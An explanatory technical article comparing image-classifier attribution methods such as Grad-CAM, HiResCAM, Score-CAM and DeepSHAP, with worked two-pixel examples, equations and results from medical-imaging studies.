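# Why Grad-CAM, DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP highlight different regions for the same image classifier, and how to choose between them

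## What an attribution map claims about a classifier

A feature attribution method explains a single prediction of a trained machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a number for its share in the model's output. For an image classifier, software usually overlays these numbers on the image as a heatmap, with warm colours for high values. Three widely used methods are Grad-CAM, which builds its map from a late layer of the network, DeepSHAP, which passes differences in the output back to the pixels, and GradientSHAP, which averages gradients at points between reference images and the input. Their heatmaps often differ, even for the same network and image.

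In an example from endoscopy, Asare, Sagoe and Kissi (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, trained a ResNet50, a common type of image network, to sort pictures of the gut into eight classes, one of them polyps. They then applied Grad-CAM and GradientSHAP to pictures in which a doctor had outlined the polyp. Grad-CAM produces a smooth blob, and its hottest point lay inside the outline on 86.8% of 500 pictures. GradientSHAP, run with the SHAP software library, produces a finer, speckled map. Because it is slow, they ran it on only 50 of the pictures, and its hottest point lay inside the outline on half of them. If those 50 are similar to the full 500, then on roughly a third of them Grad-CAM's hottest point is on the polyp while GradientSHAP's is somewhere else.

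Both maps of one such picture are for the same trained network and the same class, yet the Grad-CAM map would lead a doctor to look at the polyp and the SHAP map would lead them to look away from it. Either one method has failed, or the two maps show different quantities in the same colours.

The doctor's outline cannot settle this, because a network may recognise a polyp picture without using the polyp. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) make the same point in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* about a picture of a butterfly on a leaf. The leaf may have helped the network, so a map that highlights it is not necessarily wrong. *Rethinking Explainer Trust* (Somani and Prasad, 2025) also found that methods often highlight different regions for one fixed ResNet-50. It describes attribution maps as meant to reflect the basis of a decision, which can be much smaller than the object or partly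 outside it. We need to know what the numbers in two maps measure before we can say whether the maps contradict each other.

### The score, the gradient and the baseline

A classifier computes one number, called a logit, for each class, and the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Attribution methods explain a single number at a time, the class score. This is usually the logit of one class, as in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), and we write it as f(x) for an image x. Some work explains the probability instead, which can change the map because the probability of "polyp" also rises when the logit for "ulcerative colitis" falls, so evidence against colitis gets mixed in.

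The gradient of the class score gives, for every pixel, how fast the score changes as that pixel gets slightly brighter. In a linear model, the gradient is the list of coefficients, and multiplying each coefficient by its feature's value gives a sensible account of the output. Deep networks are not linear. Most contain many ReLUs, units that let positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero (ReLU(z) = max(0, z)). A unit stuck at zero also has a gradient of zero, which makes the gradient a less reliable account of the output.

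Sundararajan and colleagues use a one-input network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), to show how the gradient can fail as an attribution. The score rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 2, but the function is flat above x = 1, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero. Using the gradient as the attribution would give x no credit for the increase, even though x is the only input.

One way around this is to compare the input with a reference input, called the baseline. An attribution then concerns the difference between the classifier's scores for the two inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues appeal to how people assign blame, which is by imagining the cause absent and asking what would have happened. A network can't take an image with missing pixels, so the baseline stands in for absence, and for object recognition they propose a black image. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model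 Predictions*, describe the reference more loosely, as a typical, uninformative background value that the user chooses.

Grad-CAM uses the feature maps of a convolutional layer. Such a layer slides small filters across the image or the previous layer's output. Each filter produces one channel, and that channel's grid of activations is a feature map. A high value in a cell means the filter responded strongly around that place. Late layers usually have coarse grids, in which one cell covers many pixels. In *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, da Silva (2026) attributes Grad-CAM's blurriness to these coarse grids. On the same tissue images and networks, Grad-CAM gave the coarsest maps and the SHAP library's DeepSHAP routine gave the finest.

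An attribution map is an array that gives each pixel or region a number for its contribution to the class score. Arrays from different methods can look more alike than they are. *An Explainable AI Exploration of the Machine Learning Classification* (Schulze-Weddige, Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2025) applied Grad-CAM and GradientSHAP to a classifier of brain haemorrhages. Both returned an array the size of the scan, but Grad-CAM marks broad areas and stretches a small grid to reach that size. An attribution can also be negative, meaning that the pixel counted against the class. Da Silva took absolute values before comparing maps, which makes evidence for a tumour look the same as evidence against it.

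### Dividing the score among the pixels

If the attributions are shares, they ought to add up to something. Completeness is the property that they sum to the class score of the input minus that of the baseline:

φ(1) + φ(2) + … + φ(d) = f(x) − f(x′)

Here x′ is the baseline, d the number of features and φ(i) the attribution of feature i. When the baseline's score is close to zero, the attributions sum to approximately the class score. Papers on Shapley values call completeness "efficiency" or "local accuracy". Completeness fixes the total but not how it is divided among the features. For example, a score difference of 1 could be split between two pixels as 1 and 0, or as 50 and −49.

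The best-known rule for the split comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing what a group of players earns together, and Lundberg and Lee built SHAP on it, the framework that gives DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP their names. Start from the baseline and switch the features to their values in the image one at a time, in a random order. Note how much the score changes when feature i goes in. The average of that change over all possible orders is the Shapley value of i:

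φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. In the simplest version, v(S) is the score when the features in S take their values from the image and the others take their baseline values. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order.

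Two features can be added in only two orders, each with weight 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function min(x1, x2), with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 3). If x1 is added first, the minimum stays at 0, and adding x2 then raises it to 1. If x2 is added first, it contributes 0 and x1 contributes 1. Each feature therefore contributes 1/2 on average, and the two contributions sum to 1, the difference between the function's values at the input and the baseline.

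The same example shows that completeness allows more than one attribution. Integrated Gradients, introduced by Sundararajan and colleagues, adds up gradients along the straight line from baseline to input. It attributes the whole 1 to x1, because x1 is smaller than x2 at every point along that line and so sets the minimum. Both answers are complete. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring either one "somewhat subjective", and it is hard to see what fact about the function could settle the choice.

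Lundberg and Lee prove that, once you define what it means for a feature to be missing, only the Shapley value satisfies completeness and two other properties, one of which is that a feature's attribution must not fall when its contribution grows. But there are several ways to define a missing feature, and Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, find that they give very different results. In one test, they trained a linear model on ten measurements from diabetes patients, and the model ended up using three. Replacing missing features with baseline values gave the seven unused measurements zero attribution, as one would hope. Averaging instead over the patients who share the known values, which is closer to how Lundberg and Lee define SHAP, gave the unused measurements non-zero attributions.

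Calculating Shapley values exactly also takes too many runs of the model for most images, because it needs the score for every set of features, and d features have 2^d sets. Twenty features require about a million runs, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit near that number of features. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so the number of sets has more than 3,000 digits. Sampling a few random orders of the features avoids scoring every set, but a single order through 10,000 pixels still takes 10,000 runs and gives only one noisy estimate of each pixel's contribution.

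Every SHAP map of a full-size image is an approximation. *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (Young, Booth and colleagues, 2019) applied Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values from a sample of feature sets, to classifiers of skin lesions. Two runs on the same network and image gave maps with an average structural similarity of 0.92 (1 means identical). Grad-CAM, which involves no sampling, scored exactly 1, but this repeatability doesn't show that its maps are correct.

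### Three questions that a heatmap seems to answer

People tend to read a heatmap as showing where in the image the evidence lies, what would change the score, and whether the model is right.

Asare and colleagues show a picture of a healthy cecum, the pouch at the start of the colon, with a small green inset in the lower-left corner. The inset comes from ScopeGuide, a system that displays the endoscope's position. It carries no information about disease, but it appears in 96.6% of the cecum pictures in the dataset and in none from the upper gut, so a network could use it as a shortcut for recognizing the cecum. ResNet50's Grad-CAM map for this picture concentrates on the inset.

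ResNet50's accuracy barely changed when Asare and colleagues blacked out the inset in all 149 test pictures that had one, even though its maps, read as a report of where the evidence lies, suggest that it relied on the inset. Accuracy fell from 95.3% to 94.0%, a drop well within what chance would produce. The amount of heat on the inset also did not predict which network would lose accuracy. Across 40 of these pictures, ResNet50's maps put more heat on the inset than its area would suggest (1.19 times as much for Grad-CAM, 1.36 times for SHAP). The corresponding maps for a second network, a vision transformer, put less heat on the inset than its area would suggest, yet that network's accuracy fell by 4 points when the inset was blacked out, also within the range of chance.

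The blackout test is also limited because it counted only changed labels, and a class score can fall a long way before another class overtakes it. The inset may well have added to the score for "cecum" without determining the label.

Sarpong and Commey warn against using an attribution to infer which interventions would change the score. They argue that most methods compute an association relative to some reference, which is a causal effect only under assumptions that papers rarely state. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) likewise describes how people use these methods to find out which features are responsible for an output, but get a local sensitivity or a contribution relative to a baseline that the analyst chose. For an image classifier, anyone with the network can easily test an intervention by editing the pixels and running the network again, though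 the result holds only for that particular edit.

An attribution map is even weaker evidence of whether the model is right. ResNet50 labelled all 50 cecum pictures in the test set correctly, including the one with the heat on the inset. Young and colleagues found the reverse. All 30 of their networks called a harmless mole a melanoma, even though a Grad-CAM map covered almost the entire mole, where a dermatologist would want the heat. They suggest that heat on an irrelevant region could flag a prediction to ignore, but that heat on the lesion does not show that the network learned anything medically sound. That seems a fair rule of thumb, though it would have rejected a correct answer on the cecum picture.

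*Feature salience* (2026) disputes a related assumption, that strongly highlighted features must be informative about the class. It argues that the maps depend more on how much a feature stands out in the image than on how informative it is for the task. The assumption did hold in one famous case, where a heatmap for a classifier of cars and horses highlighted a photographer's watermark that turned out to be specific to one class.

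### A network with two pixels

In a network the size of ResNet50 nobody can work out by hand what each pixel contributed. With two pixels it is easy. Let the left pixel have brightness x1 = 2 and the right pixel x2 = 4, and let the network compute a single class score. There are two ways to wire it:

Wiring A: f = ReLU(3·ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2) − 1)

Wiring B: g = ReLU(ReLU(3·x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

For this input, wiring A gives ReLU(6 − 4 − 1) = 1 and wiring B gives ReLU(5 − 4) = 1. The two also agree on every other input, so they are two implementations of the same function. If 3·x1 is at least 1, the inner ReLUs on the left pixel change nothing, and both formulas reduce to ReLU(3·x1 − 1 − ReLU(x2)). If 3·x1 is less than 1, the outer ReLU in each wiring receives zero or a negative number, so both scores are 0.

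Switching pixels to black, meaning brightness 0, shows what each one does:

| Left pixel x1 | Right pixel x2 | Class score (A and B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 |

The left pixel raises the score, which drops from 1 to 0 without it. The right pixel lowers the score, which would be 5 without it. Small changes have effects in the same directions. Brightening the left pixel by 0.1 raises the score to 1.3, and brightening the right pixel by 0.1 lowers it to 0.9. When the left pixel is black, the right pixel has no effect, because the score is already zero and cannot go lower. With a black baseline, a complete attribution has to divide a total of 1 between a pixel that raises the score and one that lowers it.

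Sundararajan and colleagues argue that two networks which compute the same function should receive the same attributions, a property they call implementation invariance. Which of two sets of weights training settles on can depend on accidents such as the random starting point, and they think an explanation should not. Wirings A and B compute the same function but differ inside. After the first layer, wiring A holds the values 2 and 4 and has yet to subtract the 1, while wiring B has already subtracted it and holds 5 and 4. A method that works from the hidden layers therefore starts from different numbers in A and B, while a method that uses only the gradient of the whole function does not.

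## How Grad-CAM turns a convolutional layer into a map

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, adds up the feature maps of one layer, weighting each channel by how strongly it affects the class score. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed the method to work on almost any convolutional network without changing or retraining it. Producing a map requires one run of the network and a partial pass backwards to get the gradients, so it needs far less computation than methods that run the network on many altered copies of the image.

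### From feature maps to a heatmap

The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a convolutional layer, usually the last, and run the image through the network. Write A(k, p) for the activation of channel k in cell p of the grid.
2. Compute the gradient of the class score f with respect to each of these activations.
3. Average each channel's gradients over all Z cells. This gives one weight per channel: α(k) = (1/Z) × Σ ∂f/∂A(k, p), summed over the cells p.
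4. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add up the results.
5. Replace negative totals with zero: L(p) = ReLU( Σ α(k) × A(k, p) ), summed over the channels k.
6. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image and rescale the values for display.

Selvaraju and colleagues prefer the last convolutional layer because its filters respond to meaningful things, such as parts of objects, and its grid still records roughly where they are. In many networks, the fully connected layers that follow lose that layout because each output depends on every cell.

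For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the last grid of ResNet-50 has only 7 by 7 cells, so the whole explanation consists of 49 numbers, each covering a square of 32 by 32 pixels. Bilinear interpolation is normally used to enlarge the map, which blends neighbouring cells smoothly but adds no detail. VGG-16, an older network that Selvaraju and colleagues used in many of their experiments, has a grid of 14 by 14. Even that may be too coarse for thin objects, which they suggest is why bicycles went missing when they used the maps to help separate objects from background.

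### Averaging in the two-pixel network

In wiring A of the two-pixel network, the first layer applies a ReLU to each pixel, so it works as a convolutional layer with one channel and two cells. For the input (2, 4), its feature map is also (2, 4). The network's output is three times the left activation, minus the right activation, minus 1, so the gradients are 3 and −1, which average to 1. Grad-CAM multiplies the feature map by this average and gets (2, 4).

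The right pixel receives twice as much heat as the left, even though it lowers the score. Rescaling can make this worse. A common method subtracts the smallest value in the map and divides by the range, which turns (2, 4) into (0, 1) and leaves the left pixel, the only one that supports the class, with no heat.

Wiring B has the values (5, 4) after its first layer, with gradients of 1 and −1. The average gradient is 0, so the map is blank. (This layer treats the two pixels differently, which a real convolutional layer would not do, but Grad-CAM's formulas only need a grid of activations.) Grad-CAM does not have implementation invariance, because the two wirings compute the same function, yet it puts the most heat on the wrong pixel in one and no heat anywhere in the other.

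The problem comes from step 3. The network uses the two cells in opposite ways, and a single weight for the channel cannot capture that because it can only scale the whole feature map or flip its sign. With one channel and a positive weight, the hottest cell is always the one where the filter responded most strongly, regardless of how the rest of the network uses that response.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, leave out the averaging. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own gradient and then adds up the channels:

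H(p) = Σ ∂f/∂A(k, p) × A(k, p)

This gives (6, −4) in wiring A and (5, −4) in wiring B, with the correct signs in both. The values in wiring B add up to the class score, 1. Those in wiring A add up to 2, because HiResCAM assigns the constant −1 to neither pixel. HiResCAM therefore still depends on the wiring, but only for the left pixel's value.

### What averaging does in larger networks

Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is exact in the common case where the last convolutional layer feeds a single fully connected layer. The class score is then a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and the gradient at each cell is that cell's weight. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its gradient, which gives the same terms that the network adds up. Grad-CAM averages the weights before multiplying, so its map shows a different sum.

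They also compared the two methods on PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of photographs showing 20 kinds of object. HiResCAM's error, measured as distance from the locations the network used, was 0 for every kind of object, because for these networks the HiResCAM map is itself the ground truth. Grad-CAM's error ranged from 0.63 to 3.03. Yet averaging can make a map look more convincing even as it moves the map further from the network's calculation. Grad-CAM's maps overlapped slightly better with human outlines of the objects, by 31.8% against 29.1% on a variant of ResNet-34. Crowd workers who saw the maps side by side also judged Grad-CAM's to be larger, rounder and more focused on the object for most kinds of object.

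Averaging the gradients affects small targets most, because when only a few cells have large gradients, the average dilutes them with all the others. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, measured the share of heat that falls on a target, divided by the target's share of the image. On brain scans with small tumours, Grad-CAM scored 1.65 and HiResCAM 2.02. On PASCAL VOC, where the objects are larger, the gap was narrower, with Grad-CAM at 1.53 and HiResCAM at 1.63. HiResCAM scored lower than Grad-CAM in the earlier overlap comparison on PASCAL VOC, but that comparison used different networks and a different measure. The two measures can disagree because a small, concentrated map can have most of its heat on an object and still cover little of it.

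A more direct test uses a network whose output cannot depend on part of the image. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a network similar to VGG-16 while keeping the connections from the bottom nine rows of its last 14-by-14 grid at zero. The bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows therefore had no influence on the output, but Grad-CAM still showed heat there.

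They also prove that this happens, on average, in a simple network with random weights, wherever the unseen part of the image is not black. It happens because random channel weights are as likely to produce a negative total at a cell as a positive one, but the final ReLU keeps only the positive totals.

In the same network, HiResCAM's guarantee holds for the cells of the feature map but not for the pixels beneath them. The nine disconnected rows make up 64% of the grid, but the unseen strip is only 24% of the image. When software stretches the grid over the image, the five connected rows cover the top 80 rows of pixels, yet their cells respond to pixels as far down as row 170. A cell can therefore be hot because of something well outside the square it covers.

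### Where averaging loses nothing

These objections to averaging do not apply to the last layer of ResNet-50. Its output goes through global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with its mean, and then through one linear layer. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) introduced class activation mapping, or CAM, for networks that end this way. If w(k) is the linear layer's weight for channel k and b is its constant, the class score is

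f = Σ w(k) × [ (1/Z) × Σ A(k, p) ] + b

where the outer sum runs over channels and the inner one over cells. Swapping the sums gives

f = Σ [ (1/Z) × Σ w(k) × A(k, p) ] + b

with cells now on the outside. Each bracket is the contribution of one cell to the score, and CAM displays these contributions, up to a constant factor.

The gradient of the score with respect to A(k, p) is w(k)/Z, which is the same in every cell. Averaging the gradient over the cells therefore leaves it unchanged, so CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map, as Draelos and Carin prove. They list ResNets, DenseNets and GoogLeNet among the networks with this ending. The two-pixel network differs because it weights its two positions differently.

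At this layer, Grad-CAM has a kind of completeness, because its 49 values before the ReLU add up to the class score minus b. The baseline is a layer with all activations set to zero, which need not correspond to any real image. Fanale (2026) points out in *GRALIS* that Grad-CAM does not have this property in general.

The argument holds only for the exact output that enters the pooling. If software instead uses the last convolution inside the final block of ResNet-50, a ReLU lies between that convolution and the pooling. The ReLU has a gradient of zero in some cells, so the gradients are no longer all equal. Something similar may explain why Grad-CAM and HiResCAM differed in the tests by Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues, whose EfficientNet networks also have a nonlinear step between the last convolution and the pooling.

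In the endoscopy example, then, if Asare and colleagues took their ResNet50's Grad-CAM maps from the output of the final block, averaging cannot explain why those maps differed from the GradientSHAP maps. The coarse grid and the ReLU could still explain the difference.

### What the ReLU discards

Selvaraju and colleagues apply the ReLU to show only evidence in favour of the class. They argue that negative cells probably belong to other objects in the picture. To test this, they drew a box around the hottest region and compared it with boxes drawn by people. The error rate was 59.65% with the ReLU and 74.98% without it.

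That is good evidence that the ReLU helps to find objects, but weaker evidence that it helps to explain the network. Another version in the same test took the absolute value of every gradient, which counts evidence against a class as evidence for it. Its error rate of 58.19% was still slightly lower than standard Grad-CAM's.

Fanale calls the ReLU a display choice. It acts on each cell's total after the channels are summed, so a cell with strong evidence for the class and slightly stronger evidence against it looks the same as a cell with no evidence. The ReLU also removes any completeness the map had. HiResCAM's values for wiring B, (5, −4), add up to the class score of 1, but after a ReLU they become (5, 0), which adds up to 5.

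One remedy is to make a second map for the negative evidence. Selvaraju and colleagues reverse the sign of the gradients to highlight regions whose removal would make the network more confident in the class. This works poorly when the averaging combines positive and negative gradients. In wiring A, the weight becomes −1, both cells become negative and the ReLU leaves a blank map, although blacking out the right-hand pixel would raise the score from 1 to 5. Reversing the gradients in HiResCAM gives (0, 4), which highlights that pixel.

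### The choice of layer

Grad-CAM works at any convolutional layer, and the map depends on which one the user picks. Selvaraju and colleagues found that in VGG-16 and AlexNet, maps located the object progressively less well when taken from earlier layers, whose filters respond to small local patterns. In a 200-layer ResNet, the map changed little between most neighbouring layers but more where the grid changed size.

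Earlier layers have finer grids, though, and small targets may need them. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues calculate that a target covering a fraction ρ of the image occupies about ρ × Z of a layer's Z cells. The enlarged map peaks at the centre of a cell, so a target narrower than one cell can fall between two centres, and then no choice of weights can put the peak on it. They conclude that a target should span at least two cells in each direction, or about four in total. In their experiments, the benefit of adding a finer layer changed sign between 3.3 and 4.5 cells, close to the predicted four.

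On ResNet-50's 7-by-7 grid, four cells cover about 8% of the image. For a polyp or tumour smaller than that, the last convolutional layer alone is a poor choice for showing exactly where the evidence is.

### Grad-CAM++, LayerCAM and Score-CAM

Several later methods follow the same steps but compute the weights differently. *Grad-CAM++* (2017) is designed for images that contain several objects of the same class, or one object spread over several feature maps. In these images, plain averaging of the gradients can leave some relevant regions faint. Grad-CAM++ instead computes each weight as a weighted sum of only the positive gradients, with a separate coefficient for each cell.

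In practice these coefficients hardly vary, according to Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*. The formula in most software is

a(k, p) = 1 / ( 2 + S(k) × ∂f/∂A(k, p) )

where S(k) is the sum of all activations in channel k. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, the second term in the denominator is usually small, so the coefficients stay close to 1/2. For one picture they ranged from about 0.48 to 0.53, leaving out outliers, and 10,000 more pictures showed the same pattern. A constant factor disappears when software rescales the map. What remains is Grad-CAM with negative gradients set to zero, apart from rare cases in which the denominator comes close to zero and the coefficient explodes (the most extreme was about −1.4 million).

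Setting negative gradients to zero affects the map even at the last layer of ResNet-50. All the gradients in a channel are equal there, so this removes every channel with a negative weight. Evidence against the class can no longer cancel evidence for it, so a cell that was blank in Grad-CAM can be highlighted.

LayerCAM also sets negative gradients to zero, but then multiplies each cell by its own gradient, as HiResCAM does. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) gives the formula as ReLU( Σ ReLU(∂f/∂A(k, p)) × A(k, p) ). *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation* (2023) says LayerCAM is meant to extract meaningful features from shallow layers, where the grids are finer.

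*Score-CAM* (2019) avoids gradients, which can be noisy or vanish in deep networks. It enlarges each feature map to the size of the image, rescales its values to between 0 and 1, and multiplies the image by it, so only the regions where the filter responded stay visible. The class score for this masked image determines the channel's weight. This measures an actual effect on the output, but it takes one run of the network per channel, and the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found Score-CAM roughly eight times slower than gradient-based methods on their networks. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) describes faster successors, such as Cluster-CAM, which groups feature maps to reduce the number of runs.

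Applied to the first layer of the two-pixel network, the methods give these values before rescaling:

| Method | Wiring A | Wiring B |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | (2, 4) | (0, 0) |
| Grad-CAM with positive gradients only | (3, 6) | (2.5, 2) |
| Score-CAM | (2, 4) | (5, 4) |
| LayerCAM | (6, 0) | (5, 0) |
| HiResCAM, before ReLU | (6, −4) | (5, −4) |

Score-CAM passes its scores through a softmax over the channels, so if there is only one channel, its weight is always 1. The first three methods use one weight per channel, and in wiring A they all give the wrong pixel the highest value. LayerCAM scores the left pixel correctly but gives the right pixel the same value as a pixel that has no effect.

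### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and represents each patch by a list of numbers called a token. It has no convolutional feature maps. Successive layers mix information between the tokens through a mechanism called attention. Many of these networks add a classification token, which collects information from the patches, and the final linear layer uses only this token.

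To apply Grad-CAM to a vision transformer, users commonly take the tokens at some layer, drop the classification token and arrange the rest in a grid, which is 14 by 14 for a 224-pixel image with 16-pixel patches. Each dimension of the token vectors then serves as a channel. The channel weights can come from the average gradient over the patch tokens or from the gradient of the classification token. Other versions use the attention weights between tokens as the feature maps.

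These choices make a large difference. In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) count well over 100 plausible Grad-CAM maps for one standard transformer and a single photograph of a terrier. Some maps concentrate on the dog, others highlight its surroundings, and some look almost inverted. Maps from the final layer can be nearly blank when the weights come from the patch tokens, because only the classification token goes on to the classifier. The final values of the patch tokens therefore cannot affect the score, and their gradients are zero.

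Wall and colleagues found that only 26 of 175 papers applying Grad-CAM or a related method to vision transformers justified their adaptation or cited earlier work as its basis. These omissions also complicate comparisons between networks. For example, Asare and colleagues found less heat on the endoscope's inset for a transformer than for ResNet50, but another adaptation might have given the transformer a different map.

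Tests of how well these maps reflect the network have had mixed results. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) used a deletion test, which removes the hottest regions first and tracks how quickly the score falls (lower results are better). Grad-CAM on the last layer of a small transformer scored 0.492, no better than removing regions at random (0.480). Attention rollout, which combines the attention strengths of all layers, scored 0.221. Using the last layer may be part of the problem, since Wall and colleagues found blank maps there. But Grad-CAM did no better on the convolutional networks in the same study (0.495 to 0.525), so the transformer may not be the cause.

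Grad-CAM did much better in a test on breast scans. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) applied seven methods to a classifier built on DINOv3, a recent vision transformer. When they removed patches by blocking attention to them, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 on deletion, where lower is better, against 0.417 for HiResCAM and 0.512 for a random order. Grad-CAM also beat HiResCAM when they restored patches to an empty image. Averaging seems to have helped here, which does not contradict Draelos and Carin's proof, because the proof does not cover transformers. However, the test used a single classifier that was only 57% accurate on three classes.

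Newer methods for transformers try to keep the negative evidence that Grad-CAM's ReLU discards. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) presents BiCAM, which shows evidence both for and against a class. The paper's test removes patches from most to least important, then in reverse order, and takes the difference between the two results. On ImageNet, BiCAM scored 0.382, slightly ahead of a related method, AGCAM, at 0.369. The whole advantage came from removing the least important patches first, as AGCAM was marginally better at finding the most important ones. BiCAM's lead was larger on pictures with objects of two classes (0.463 against 0.427 on PASCAL VOC), where one object can count as evidence against the other's class.

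## How DeepSHAP passes score differences back to the pixels

DeepSHAP runs the network on the image and on a baseline, then passes the resulting difference in the class score back to the pixels. It does this for every baseline in a background set and averages the results. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) introduced the backward step as a separate method, DeepLIFT.

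### Multipliers in place of gradients

Shrikumar and colleagues wanted a method that still works where the gradient is zero. In one of their examples, the output rises with the sum of two inputs until it reaches 1 and then stays flat. At the input (1, 1), both gradients are zero. Setting either input to zero also leaves the output unchanged, because the other input keeps it at 1. Both tests suggest that neither input matters, even though the two inputs together produce the whole output.

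DeepLIFT records how far each unit's activation on the image differs from its activation on the baseline. Write Δ for such a difference. Each connection then gets a multiplier, which is the part of the later unit's Δ that comes from the earlier unit, divided by the earlier unit's Δ. Three rules determine the multipliers:

- **Linear rule.** A convolutional or fully connected layer computes y = b + Σ w(i) × x(i), so Δy = Σ w(i) × Δx(i). The multiplier from x(i) to y is the weight w(i). The constant b is the same in both runs and drops out.
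- **Rescale rule.** For a unit with a single input, such as a ReLU, the multiplier is Δy/Δx. If Δx is almost zero, the gradient takes its place.
- **Chain rule.** The multiplier from x to a later unit z is Σ m(x → y(j)) × m(y(j) → z), summed over the units y(j) between them.

A pixel's attribution is its multiplier to the class score times its difference from the baseline. The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), so DeepLIFT satisfies completeness, which Shrikumar and colleagues call "summation-to-delta".

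The flat example can be written as 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2). Between the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0. The multiplier is therefore 1/2, and x1 and x2 each get an attribution of 1/2.

Only the Rescale rule differs from ordinary backpropagation. Backpropagation computes gradients using the slope of the ReLU at the input, which is either 0 or 1, while Rescale uses the average slope between baseline and input, which can be anything from 0 to 1. Rescale still needs only one backward pass. Using the average slope also prevents sudden jumps in the contributions. For example, ReLU(x − 10) outputs 0.01 at x = 10.01. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives x a contribution of 10.01, offset by −10 for the constant, but just below x = 10 it gives x a contribution of 0. Rescale with a baseline of 0 gives x a contribution of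 0.01 at x = 10.01, equal to the output.

### The two-pixel network with a black baseline

In wiring A, the first ReLUs pass both pixels through unchanged, so their multipliers are 1. The outer ReLU's input rises from −1 for the black baseline to 1 for the image (2, 4), while its output rises from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1/2. The left pixel gets 2 × 3 × 1/2 = 3 and the right pixel gets 4 × (−1) × 1/2 = −2.

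In wiring B, the ReLU on the left pixel receives −1 for the baseline and 5 for the image. Its input rises by 6 and its output rises from 0 to 5, so its multiplier is 5/6. The outer ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1. The left pixel gets 2 × 3 × 5/6 = 5 and the right pixel gets 4 × (−1) = −4.

Both answers add up to the score difference of 1 and have the correct signs. This is better than Grad-CAM, which highlighted the wrong pixel most strongly in wiring A and produced a blank map for wiring B. But because the two wirings compute the same function, only one of the answers can match the exact Shapley values.

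Those values follow from the four scores in the first section's table. If the left pixel is added first, it raises the score by 5, and the right pixel then lowers it by 4. If the right pixel is added first, the score doesn't change, and the left pixel then raises it by 1. The average change is 3 for the left pixel and −2 for the right, which matches the answer for wiring A.

Even that match is a coincidence of the chosen input, as a slightly darker right pixel shows:

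| Image | Rescale, wiring A | Rescale, wiring B | Exact Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | (3, −2) | (5, −4) | (3, −2) |
| (2, 3) | (4, −2) | (5, −3) | (3.5, −1.5) |

### Averaging over a background set

For each baseline x′ in the background set, DeepLIFT's attributions sum to f(x) − f(x′). DeepSHAP's attributions are averages of these, so they sum to

f(x) − (1/N) × Σ f(x′)

where N is the number of baselines. A DeepSHAP map therefore divides up the gap between this image's score and the average score of the background images. If the background images already score highly for the class, the total can be negative even for an image that the network classifies correctly.

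Lundberg and Lee's original version, Deep SHAP, instead used one baseline, the average of the background images. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019) corrected this in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*. They prove that if missing features take their values from a randomly chosen background image, the Shapley values equal the average of those computed for each background image separately. Filling in pixels this way assumes that the missing pixels are independent of the visible ones, as Lundberg and Lee also assume.

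The two versions agree for linear models but not for networks. Suppose the background set for wiring A contains a black image, (0, 0), with a score of 0, and the image (2, 0), with a score of 5. The attributions for (2, 4) are (3, −2) relative to the black image and (0, −4) relative to the other. Their average is (1.5, −3), which sums to −1.5, the score of 1 for (2, 4) minus the average background score of 2.5. The average of the two background images is (1, 0), which has a score of 2. Using it as the only baseline gives (3, −4), which doubles the left pixel's attribution from 1.5 to 3.

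Computation grows in proportion to the number of baselines, so a background set of 100 images takes about 100 times as much as one baseline. That is still far less than calculating exact Shapley values requires.

### Why the result only approximates Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee proposed building the Shapley values of a whole network from those of its parts, which are easy to compute. A ReLU has only one input, so that input's Shapley value is all of Δy. In a linear unit, each input's Shapley value is w × Δx. Deep SHAP turns these values into multipliers and combines them with the chain rule. The result is exact if every part is linear.

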